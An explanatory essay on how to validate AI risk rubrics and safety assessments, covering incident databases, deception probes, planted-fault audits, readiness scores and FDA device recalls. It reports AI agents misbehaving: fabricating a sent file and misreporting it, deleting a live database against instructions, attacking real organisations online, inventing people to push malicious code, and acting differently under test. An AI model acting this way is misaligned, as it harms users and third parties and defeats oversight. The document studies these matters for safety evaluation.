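The AIGovOps Foundation's list describes the cause of each failure, the damage and the control that would have helped. For twenty entries, from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to an Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, that control is a "checklist receipt", a record that someone manually confirmed certain checks before launch. Some of these entries also name a second tool.

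The list includes no harmless launches, so we can't tell whether the checklist that would have helped in all 20 failures would also have raised concerns about nearly every product launched in those years. If so, it would be no more informative than Rubric B.

Some entries cast doubt on the claim even without non-cases for comparison. According to the list, the 737 MAX had already been through a certification process, which failed to catch the danger. Volkswagen's engineers designed software to cheat emissions tests, and people committing fraud can also lie on a checklist. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed after insiders misused customers' money. The list assumes that the people involved in each of these cases would have filled in the checklist honestly, but they might not have.

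The choice of cases is also loose. Two entries concern the same recall of Tesla cars. Another concerns the Apple Card, which drew accusations of bias against women. That entry records that New York's financial regulator found no breach of fair lending law, so on the regulator's view it would be a non-case.

The list does show how a standard set of checks could apply to very different failures, which may be useful for training.

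#### The OWASP ranking

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most important security risks in software built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson, who both lead the project, tested whether the experts' ranking agreed with the record of real incidents. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. The researchers used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into the same 20 categories, then estimated how common each category was after correcting for sorting errors.

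The two rankings agreed only weakly. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the agreement could be due to chance.

The experts may have been right even where their rankings differed from the incident data. They ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers defend against it so actively that few successful attacks become public. The experts ranked attacks on an agent's stored memory fourth, but these came sixteenth in the incident data, perhaps because they are too new to have left many reports. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among experts and second among incidents, partly because the data included many news stories about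 deepfakes.

Lambros and Wilson also describe the expert ranking as robust, because four other language models did not improve on the original sorting of incidents. The ranking from their original classifier correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from 1,200 incidents that one reviewer labelled by hand. This is reasonable evidence that a different classifier would not change the order of the incident counts much, although a second reviewer might have chosen different labels. Neither result shows that the experts ranked the risks correctly.

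The OWASP check is about a taxonomy, so it would not test a risk rubric even if the agreement had been perfect. A person who knows that prompt injection is more common than memory attacks still can't tell which chatbot someone will attack next.

#### RiskLens

RiskLens is meant to help the makers of a new product learn from other people's failures. It compares the product with incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection, and shows the five that seem most relevant. Tang and colleagues trained it on 50,000 pairs of products and incidents, using relevance ratings from the language model GPT-4o.

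They then ran what looks like a test of prediction. They applied RiskLens, trained on data up to October 2024, to 150 products from the following 20 months. For each product, GPT-4o compared the incident that RiskLens ranked first with the one that a simple text-matching method ranked first, with the sources hidden. It rated the RiskLens choice more relevant for 128 of the 150 products (85%).

This shows that RiskLens's choices still match GPT-4o's relevance judgements on newer products. GPT-4o also supplied the training ratings, which accounts for some of that agreement. One of the researchers made the same judgement for 50 of the earlier comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring but limited evidence. Nobody checked whether any of the 150 products later caused the kind of harm RiskLens had pointed to, or any harm at all.

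Unlike the other three projects, RiskLens has a list of 10,443 products that the researchers collected without regard to harm. Someone could give each of the older products a risk score using only its original listing, then search for later incidents. But the products in the paper's examples are mostly small, such as an email marketing tool and a digital wallet, while many of the incidents involve famous systems such as ChatGPT and Alexa. The list might contain hardly any products with recorded incidents, and a small product could cause harm without any journalist noticing.

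### Circular tests

If an auditor tests a rubric on the same incidents its criteria came from, the test is circular, and even worthless criteria can do well.

Suppose an auditor has 20 incidents and 100 possible criteria. Each criterion is true of 10% of all deployments, and none is related to harm. By chance, some will be true of 5 or 6 of the 20 incidents instead of the expected 2. If the auditor picks the five most common and flags any system that meets at least one of them, the rubric will typically catch about three quarters of the 20 incidents. It will catch 41% of new incidents, the same percentage as it flags among all deployments.

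The circularity would be more direct in CORTEX, because the number of incidents is an input to the score. The 14 groups that score above 0.70 contain 447 of the table's 624 incidents (72%). A researcher who reported that the top half of the groups "captured" 72% of incidents would mostly be restating the incident counts used to compute the score.

A test can also be circular if the same users shape both the system and the standard for judging it. After interviewing users, Tang and colleagues added 13 new features to RiskLens, such as the failure mechanism and the groups at risk. They also rewrote GPT-4o's judging instructions to reflect what those users cared about. The new version then won 91% of its comparisons with the text-matching method, while the old version had won 86% under the old instructions. The new features may be an improvement, but the two percentages can't establish that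 because the judging instructions also changed.

The published OWASP list for 2026 gives the incident data a quarter of the weight and the expert vote the rest, so comparing the list with the same incidents would be partly circular. Lambros and Wilson point out that what the experts have recently read influences them, so their vote is not fully independent of well-publicised incidents either.

Testing a rubric only on later incidents avoids this problem, but which incidents are recorded still depends on publicity. Suppose a rubric flags every system from a well-known company. These systems make up 20% of deployments and are no more dangerous than the rest, but journalists report half of their incidents and only 5% of the others. The rubric will appear to catch 71% of incidents while flagging 20% of systems, and the flagged systems will seem ten times as risky as the rest. If journalists keep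 the same habits, the rubric will perform equally well on next year's incidents.

### Describing a system from the report of its failure

An auditor who scores a failed system as it was before launch needs to know what its developer intended it to do, but incident databases seldom include launch documents. The auditor can give a language model the incident report, have it write the statement of purpose that the developer might have written before launch, and apply the rubric to that statement.

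Even if the auditor removes every mention of harm, the incident report can still affect the risk score. A journalist writing about a teenager who came to depend on a chatbot will describe it as a companion for lonely young people, though the company may have launched it as a general assistant. A statement based on the article is likely to mention emotional support and young users, both of which would add points on many rubrics, while a statement based on the launch announcement might mention neither. Telling the language model to ignore the outcome would not help much, because the outcome determined which facts the journalist included.

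Harmless systems have no incident reports, so the auditor would probably describe them from their marketing material. This difference in sources alone could make their scores differ from those of harmful systems.

Language models also tend to fill in missing information when their instructions don't let them leave it blank. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose exactly one value for each of eight features of every product and incident, including the scale of operation and the intended users. It did so for all 755 newer products, but as the researchers note, complete answers are not necessarily accurate. Similarly, the classifier behind the OWASP ranking assigned every incident to one of the 20 risks, although the human reviewer found that about 38% of the hand-labelled incidents belonged to none of them.

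Kumar and colleagues let their curators mark facts as unknown. For all 487 records, the public sources did not establish what access the agent had to tools. They also contained too little information for the researchers to analyse how reversible the agent's actions were. These are among the facts a pre-deployment rubric needs most. If a language model fills them in when a rubric is tested on similar reports, many of the scores will rest on guesses.

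An auditor could measure the bias from reconstruction on failed systems whose original launch documents survive. One group of raters would score the original documents and another the reconstructed statements. If the reconstructed statements score higher on average, the method exaggerates the rubric's sensitivity, and the gap shows roughly by how much. The result might not apply to obscure systems, since the ones with surviving documents are likely to be well known.

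### What incidents can add to a rubric

Incident databases are much better at showing what a rubric has left out. One well-documented failure proves that a kind of failure can happen, however many similar failures went unreported.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of failures that a set of tests can miss. In each of InjecAgent's 1,054 tests for AI agents, an attacker has hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. An agent could pass every test in InjecAgent and still do this, so anyone who relies on those tests alone has a specific reason to add others.

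The same reasoning applies to a rubric. If its only questions about security concern outside attackers, the Replit incident shows that it also needs to ask what an agent could destroy by mistake. (Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, as they disclose, but this argument depends on public events that anyone can check.)

Some evidence suggests that past incidents help people think of more risks. Tang and colleagues had 21 people with AI experience sketch how they would assess a product, use RiskLens, and then revise their sketches. The participants said they had considered a wider range of risks and relied more on evidence. One said that an earlier judgement had been a gut feeling, and that the incidents made it possible to justify the rating. The study had no control group and the participants rated their own plans, so we don't know whether the incidents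 improved the plans or a second attempt would have been better anyway.

A rubric built only from incident reports would hardly cover the attacks on stored memory that OWASP's experts ranked fourth. A lack of incidents is therefore a poor reason to remove a criterion from a rubric, although incidents can be a reason to add one.

Kumar and colleagues state that none of the counts in their registry estimates how often agents fail, how risky a particular vendor is or how well a safeguard works. They add that the number of records of each kind should not determine which tests to prioritise. The Replit incident is a good reason to ask whether a coding agent can delete live data without approval. How many points the answer should add to a risk score depends on how many agents have the same access and never delete anything. Counting those agents requires a list of deployments that includes those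 without incidents.

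## Testing safety assessments on AI models built or chosen to misbehave

Researchers who can't rely on records of real incidents can create their own cases. They train an AI model to have a particular fault, or give it a prompt that reliably makes it misbehave, and check whether a safety assessment detects the problem. They may also run the same assessment on models or conversations without the fault for comparison.

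Natural examples, especially of deception, are scarce and hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model that says something false may be mistaken. The statement is strategic deception only if the model is trying to make someone believe something false, which depends on what the model believes and wants. They thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings.

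Testing a detector on models built to misbehave is a case-control validation. The cases may carry traces of how the researchers made them, and the controls usually don't, so a detector can do well by recognising those traces. Medical findings on comparing severe cases with healthy controls apply more directly to deception detectors than to risk rubrics, because a deception detector, like a diagnostic test, looks for something already present.

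### Models told to lie

Many deception detectors are linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for such a probe in 2025. Kumar tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The cases were 1,000 answers the model gave to factual questions when told to answer falsely, and the controls were 1,000 answers it gave when told to be honest. The AUC was at least 0.998 at every size.

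However, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct because the model had failed to lie. In the two model sizes that Kumar checked, the probe separated these answers from the honest ones as well as it separated the real lies. If Kumar had counted them as non-cases, nearly all of them would have been false alarms. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, as Kumar allows, but it may also have detected only the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model deceives someone of its own accord.

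Kumar also trained and tested probes on two other kinds of deception: role-play as a deceptive character, and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. Each probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the kind it was trained on. When Kumar tested probes on a different kind, 11 of the 24 results were worse than chance. The lowest AUC was 0.147, for a probe trained on instructed lies and tested on contradicted beliefs. That probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive in 85% of pairs. Part of the problem may be that the training examples were too alike, since probes trained on several writing styles worked well on instructed lies in unfamiliar styles.

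Accuracy also depends on the model under test. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments written by language models. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models but were over 90% accurate on some larger ones.

Some of the labels are doubtful as well. In one scenario that Smith and colleagues examined, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own stiff posture and rush of adrenaline, as a novelist might. When they asked it who would write prompts like those in this benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. The model may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone, in which case its answer should be labelled a non-case.

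Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If researchers label deception by reading the model's written reasoning, any deception it doesn't write down ends up among the honest controls. If a detector caught that deception, the result would be counted as a false positive, as happened with the tuberculosis test when cultures missed an infection.

### Models with a planted fault

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

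These averages combine very different success rates. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged across tools, the success rate also varied with the combination of training methods, from 22.2% for the models that were hardest to audit to 51.3% for the easiest. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble.

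All 56 models had a planted fault, so these figures are all sensitivities. The agent also had to make ten guesses about each model, so it would have made ten false guesses about a model with no fault.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why the missing half matters. Suppose a test finds harm in a share q₁ of unsafe models and a share q₀ of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

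$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If q₁ is 90%, a clean result cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value when q₀ is 10%, but only to two-thirds when q₀ is 85%. A developer who knows only that an audit finds 58% of planted faults therefore can't tell how reassuring a clean audit should be.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes. An AI agent could work out the purpose of the training by comparing activations from before and after it, even when the models were processing seemingly unrelated text. Minder and colleagues call the traces left by this training "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training.

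Something similar probably helped in AuditBench. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this. But one tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training examples. With that tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of two such models. A model that had learned the same favouritism from ordinary training might not generate such users.

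### Why planted faults are still useful

Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which models are faulty, and researchers who plant a fault know that it is there. They can also change how subtle it is while keeping everything else the same. AuditBench has the same 14 behaviours in models trained in four different ways. On the hardest type of model, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat. A benchmark with only the easiest type would have made several of those tools look helpful. Reports of real incidents could hardly support such a comparison, because they vary in too many ways at once.

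Planted faults are especially useful for showing that an assessment fails. If they are easier to find than natural faults, an assessment that misses them will probably miss natural ones too. One exception, discussed by Smith and colleagues, is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. This looks more like a reflex than a plan, so a detector could miss it and still recognise a calculated lie.

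### From a balanced test to ordinary traffic

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. It gave AI agents 477 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each of which put the agent under some pressure, such as a corrupted file or a limit on searches. Each task had a matching version without the pressure. In one task, an agent had to forward an email containing a return label but couldn't read the attachment. Without being told to lie, it made up a label file, gave it the original filename and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

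A language model judged which agents had misled their users. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained such claims. The AUC can be high despite this low detection rate because it also reflects performance at thresholds that would cause far too many false alarms in practice.

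The 1% false-alarm rate is per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, about 15% of harmless runs of that length would have at least one.

Comparisons between detectors are more dependable than the figures for any one detector, provided all are tested on the same cases and controls. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with other monitors at a shared false-positive rate of 1%. For each agent tested, the best probe flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour began than either a separate monitoring model or the agent's own reports. On one large model, the probe's lead over the monitoring model was 25 to 28 percentage points. This is good evidence that the probes are better at catching misbehaviour of this kind, but we can't infer from it how many of their alarms would be correct in ordinary use.

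The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that 1 in 10,000 conversations is deceptive. In a million conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 others, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. In a balanced test with 1,000 deceptive conversations and 1,000 others, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

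Reviewers could still use the detector to find 95% of the deceptive conversations by reading 1% of the traffic. But a single alarm would be a poor reason to accuse a model of deception. If the detector caught only 19% of the subtler lies that occur in real use, about one alarm in 500 would be right.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A test with 1,000 controls can't establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 0.3%, and at that rate 97% of alarms in ordinary traffic would be wrong. The investigator would need about 32,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. These conversations should come from ordinary use, so that they include role-play, honest mistakes and frank admissions of failure.

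Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of these conversations correctly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the problem in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, when they asked language models to predict risks in recorded agent runs. Where most actions were safe, a model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of the risky ones.

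### A readiness score tested on its own traps

Broader pre-deployment scores face the same difficulties. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes the ProofAgent Index (PAI), which rates how ready an AI agent is for release from 0 to 100. PAI is the geometric mean of four scores, which cover the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and its governance, such as who owns it and how they would roll it back. One very low score therefore lowers PAI sharply, and serious findings also cap it.

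Bousetouane tested PAI on 12 agents, made by giving each of three language models a poor and a full setup in both finance and healthcare. The poor setup had weak instructions, limited guardrails and incomplete governance documents. Each agent first faced 25 turns of adversarial tests, or "traps", which went into its PAI. It then faced 10 turns with different traps, which decided whether it passed or failed. Eight agents failed, and PAI had an AUC of 0.98. The table also gives defect rates from a larger run of 10,000 turns.

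| Language model | Setup | PAI (finance, healthcare) | Turns with a defect | Result on the 10 new turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Poor | 20, 23 | 98% | Both failed |
| Middle | Poor | 53, 54 | 50% | Both failed |
| Strong | Poor | 55, 57 | 49% | Both failed |
| Weak | Full | 70, 80 | 52% | Both failed |
| Middle | Full | 80, 91 | 0.5% | Both passed |
| Strong | Full | 91, 92 | 0.8% | Both passed |

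Using different traps for the score and the outcome avoids one kind of circularity, but both sets came from the same software, ProofAgent Harness, and were scored by the same process. The AUC is therefore something like the agreement between two halves of an exam, which can be very close even if neither half predicts how well a student will do at work. Bousetouane, who works at ProofAgent.ai, cautions that the defect rates are not expected failure rates in production. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. An agent that behaved better under test could do so on both sets of traps, and the agreement between the sets wouldn't reveal it.

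The agents were also easy to tell apart. Every agent that failed belonged to a group with defects in about half its turns or more, while the groups that passed had defects in fewer than 1% of turns. The two weak models with a full setup failed more subtly. PAI rated both "ready with caveats", above its review threshold of 65, so it missed them. A threshold of 85 would have flagged both, along with one agent that passed.

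In the published table, the governance score alone has an AUC of 0.88, even though a plan for rolling back an agent can't change how the agent responds to a trap. The AUC is high because the agents with better governance documents also had better instructions and guardrails.

Bousetouane argues that behaviour in tests is not enough to judge readiness, and reports an AUC of only 0.80 for the behaviour score alone. But in the published table, every agent that failed has a behaviour score of about 52 or less and every agent that passed has at least 96, so the AUC should be 1, not 0.80. On these numbers, the other three scores added nothing to the prediction. Good governance may well matter after launch, when someone has to notice a fault and withdraw the agent, but the study didn't follow any of the 12 agents into real use.

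## Following every deployment, or a proper sample of them

Most tests of AI risk scores, like Bousetouane's, end before the systems are deployed. Testing the scores after deployment requires a list of every system launched, including the harmless ones, and a record of what later happened to each. American regulators keep such a list for one kind of AI.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has cleared for sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 of these devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls.

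The 6.3% understates the risk over a device's life, because the FDA had cleared many of the devices only recently. After allowing for the different lengths of follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Each figure is adjusted for the other feature, as well as for the period of clearance and the medical specialty. The researchers took validation status from the public summaries that accompany clearance, so a later recall could not have influenced it.

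Lee and colleagues also report that 40% of the recalled devices from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones. These percentages describe only recalled devices, so they have the same limits as the cases-only audits described earlier.

Even with the odds ratio, a hospital can't work out how likely an unvalidated device is to be recalled, because the letter doesn't give the share of devices that lack validation. If half of the devices lacked validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean recalls for about 9% of them and 3.5% of the rest.

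It is also unclear why public companies had more recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press them to launch faster. But public companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, so they may sell more of each device, which gives a fault more chances to be found. They may also have more staff dedicated to finding and reporting faults.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. The study left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, although an update is an obvious way to fix a faulty algorithm. A device that misses tumours in one group of patients may never be recalled if nobody notices. A manufacturer can also recall a device before it has hurt anyone.

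A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence about validation. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%). Devices with no information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies (interval 0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues call this an association, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

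It also includes 2.8, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They compared different groups, and Ren and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero. Both studies drew on FDA authorisations over much the same years, so they must share many devices and shouldn't count as two independent tests. Missing validation looks like a plausible rubric criterion, but its weight is very uncertain.

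The strongest association in the second study was with problem reports. Devices flagged by a tool that monitors such reports were recalled at 4.28 times the rate of other devices (1.01 to 13.10). Assessors don't have those reports before launch, so a pre-deployment rubric can't include them.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

Testers of AI agents can also calculate how often incidents occur, because they know how many times the agents ran. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a simulated network to break into. Its *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), across seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer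 refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The 8.2% is an average over the mix of models that AISI happened to test. If every run had used Mythos 5, the figure might have been around 21%.

The test conditions are a much greater limit on what the rate shows about other settings. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

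The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. If the 122 runs had been independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 4% to 14%, so the real uncertainty is wider. AISI has also changed its procedures. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls and live monitoring, so the August figure may not apply to AISI's current tests.

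Anthropic found a far lower rate in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with AISI's one in 12.

AISI counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's agents all had open internet access, but Anthropic searched runs in which Claude could have obtained access, a much looser condition. Because of these differences, the results don't show that Anthropic's tests were nearly 2,000 times safer.

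Anthropic (2026) later explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as severe. Seven affected runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The number of affected runs had risen by one, but the much larger denominator made the apparent rate almost 3,000 times lower.

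A useful denominator includes only cases in which the event could have happened. For a rubric, this means counting only deployments that were in use. Including products that were announced but never switched on would make the false-positive rate and the base rate harder to interpret.

### Designs that save scoring

Scoring thousands of deployments by hand could take months, and nearly all of that work would go into systems that did no harm. Epidemiologists have several study designs that avoid most of this scoring and still describe the whole population.

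In a nested case-control study, investigators begin with a cohort in which they know everyone's outcome. They score every case but only a random sample of the non-cases. The leg-clot study described earlier used this design. Biesheuvel and colleagues recommend it when the outcome is rare, the test is expensive, or the data are already stored.

Because investigators know the size of the cohort, they know what fraction *s* of the non-cases they scored, and each one stands for 1/*s* non-cases. If the score flags *a* cases and *b* of the sampled non-cases,

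$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{a}{a+b/s}$$

In a case-cohort study, investigators choose the comparison group at the start by drawing a random sample of the whole cohort, regardless of what happens to its members later. They then add every case that occurs outside the sample. If 50 of 5,000 deployments have an incident, a random sample of 200 will contain on average 2 of the cases and 198 non-cases, and each sampled non-case will represent 25 non-cases in the cohort. The random sample also gives a direct estimate of the flag rate.

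With this design, an auditor can use one sample to study several outcomes. The same 200 scores could be compared separately with those of systems that leaked data, systems that discriminated and systems that injured someone. A nested study would usually draw new controls for each outcome.

Neither design guarantees that the facts behind a score date from before the outcome. *Pivotal Evaluation of the Accuracy of a Biomarker Used for Classification or Prediction* (Pepe, Feng and colleagues, 2008) proposed a design that does, called PRoBE (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation). Investigators enrol people from the population in which doctors would use the test, and store blood from all of them before anyone knows the outcome. When enough cases have occurred, the investigators choose cases and controls at random, and the laboratory tests their stored blood without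 knowing who fell ill.

For an AI system, the equivalent of the blood sample is a file of launch documents, which might include the statement of purpose, the tools the system can use, the expected number of users and the results of any safety tests. Storing a file takes almost no effort, but scoring it takes an expert's time, so raters score files only once the auditor knows which ones are needed. They score them blind.

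An archive like this would also let people test a rubric that did not exist when the systems launched. The people who write the rubric must not have learned from the incidents in the archive, or the test becomes circular again. The archive also has to store documents by the same rules for every system. If developers add documents to a system's file after complaints begin, the archive will have the same fault as the hospital records in the sepsis study.

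### A register of 5,000 deployments

Suppose a regulator has a register of 5,000 deployments and a file of launch documents for each. Over the next two years, 50 of the deployments have a serious incident. An auditor takes the files of all 50 and of a random 200 of the other 4,950, removes anything that reveals the outcome, and mixes the files. Raters then apply a rubric whose criteria and threshold were fixed before the first incident.

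| Group | In the register | Scored | Flagged | Each scored file stands for | Estimated flags in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 50 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Non-cases | 4,950 | 200 | 30 | 24.75 | 742.5 |

The sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 85%, and neither needs weighting. The predictive value does:

$$\frac{40}{40+30\times24.75}=\frac{40}{782.5}=5.1\%$$

Without the weights, 40 of the 70 flags would be correct, or 57%. The true figure of 5.1% compares with a base rate of 1%, and with about 0.2% among unflagged deployments. The rubric would therefore be useful for deciding which systems to review first, even though 19 of every 20 flags would be false alarms. (For a logistic model, the intercept correction described earlier does the same job as the weights.)

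The raters scored 250 files instead of 5,000. Sampling the non-cases leaves the false-positive rate uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 21%. This puts the predictive value in the register between 3.8% and 7.0%. Scoring 800 non-cases would narrow that range to between 4.4% and 6.0%. The number of flagged cases adds no uncertainty about this register, because the raters scored every case. But 50 incidents are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely for future systems, and its interval runs from 67% to 89%.

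The auditor doesn't have to sample all non-cases at the same rate. Suppose 950 of them have wide reach and the auditor wants to look at these more closely. The raters could score 100 of the 950 and 100 of the other 4,000. Each wide-reach file would then have a weight of 9.5 deployments, and each of the others a weight of 40. If the rubric flags 60 of the wide-reach files and 4 of the others, it would flag about 570 + 160 = 730 non-cases in the register, or 15%. Ignoring the weights would give 32%.

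All this assumes that the 4,950 non-cases did no harm. The auditor can check by having inspectors look for unreported incidents in the 200 sampled systems. Finding two would suggest about 50 unreported cases in the register, which would double the base rate to 2%. The estimated sensitivity would also change, from 80% to 90% if the rubric had flagged both of the newly found cases, or to 40% if it had flagged neither. An estimate that depends so heavily on two systems is very imprecise, and reporting 80% with confidence would hide that.

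### What the checklists ask about selection

QUADAS-2, a checklist for diagnostic test studies, and PROBAST (2019), one for prediction model studies, both include questions about how investigators chose their participants. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates PROBAST to cover machine learning as well as regression. *TRIPOD+AI* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what prediction model studies should report, so a study can follow it faithfully and still have a poor design.

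| Checklist | What it asks about participants |
|---|---|
| QUADAS-2 | Did the study enrol a consecutive or random sample, avoid a case-control design and avoid inappropriate exclusions? |
| PROBAST | Did the data come from a suitable source, such as a cohort, a trial or a nested case-control study? Were all inclusions and exclusions appropriate? |
| PROBAST+AI | Much the same, with separate assessments of how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it |
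| TRIPOD+AI | Where and when did the data arise, how well do they represent the target population, who was eligible, and what treatment did they receive? |

The question about case-control designs is the least suited to deployments. A reviewer who applied it literally would mark down the study of 5,000 deployments for choosing systems by outcome, even though its sample is representative of the register. PROBAST is better here because it allows nested designs and its analysis section includes a question on whether the researchers accounted for how they sampled controls. A reviewer using PROBAST would still mark down an ordinary comparison of notorious failures with conveniently chosen successes.

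The question about exclusions applies directly to deployed systems. An auditor who drops systems with thin documentation, or systems that their makers withdrew within a month, should have to justify it. TRIPOD+AI's question about treatment also applies if "treatment" includes safeguards that operators added because of the score.

Some of the most useful questions for AI rubrics are outside the sections on participants. PROBAST includes questions about whether assessors rated the predictors without knowing the outcome, and whether every predictor would be available when someone needs the prediction. Most scores reconstructed from incident reports would be ruled out by those two questions.

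An AI version of these checklists should also include a question about what counts as one participant. A patient is one person, but the unit for AI systems can be as unclear as it was when counting deployments in the EU AI Act's tiers.

### Few registers and few incidents

The FDA cohort was possible because companies need the agency's permission to sell a medical device. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a basic obstacle to regulating AI in general is the lack of any standard way to track its use and the consequences. They propose a reporting system like those for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to report a narrow class of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser ones. They warn that broader reporting requirements could discourage people from reporting or overwhelm regulators with poor data.

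This system would give auditors better cases than newspapers do. But it is passive, meaning it relies on reports of harm, so it would not list the deployments that caused none. An auditor would also need a register of all deployments. Until one exists, an auditor can use a narrower list, such as every AI tool that one hospital group has bought, as long as nobody applies the results to very different tools.

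Riley and colleagues show how much worse a risk score can perform in a new setting, using one that estimates the chance of a clot in a leg vein. Among patients the score rated as low risk, 3% had a clot in the hospital clinics where researchers developed it, but 12% did in primary care. The two settings had different kinds of patients.

The number of incidents is another limit. Riley and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 100 events for testing a prediction model, and a more recent proposal of 200 for checking calibration. At a base rate of 1%, reaching those numbers would take 10,000 and 20,000 deployments. The 5,000-deployment register has 50 incidents, half the suggested minimum, and Lee and colleagues had only 60 recalled devices.

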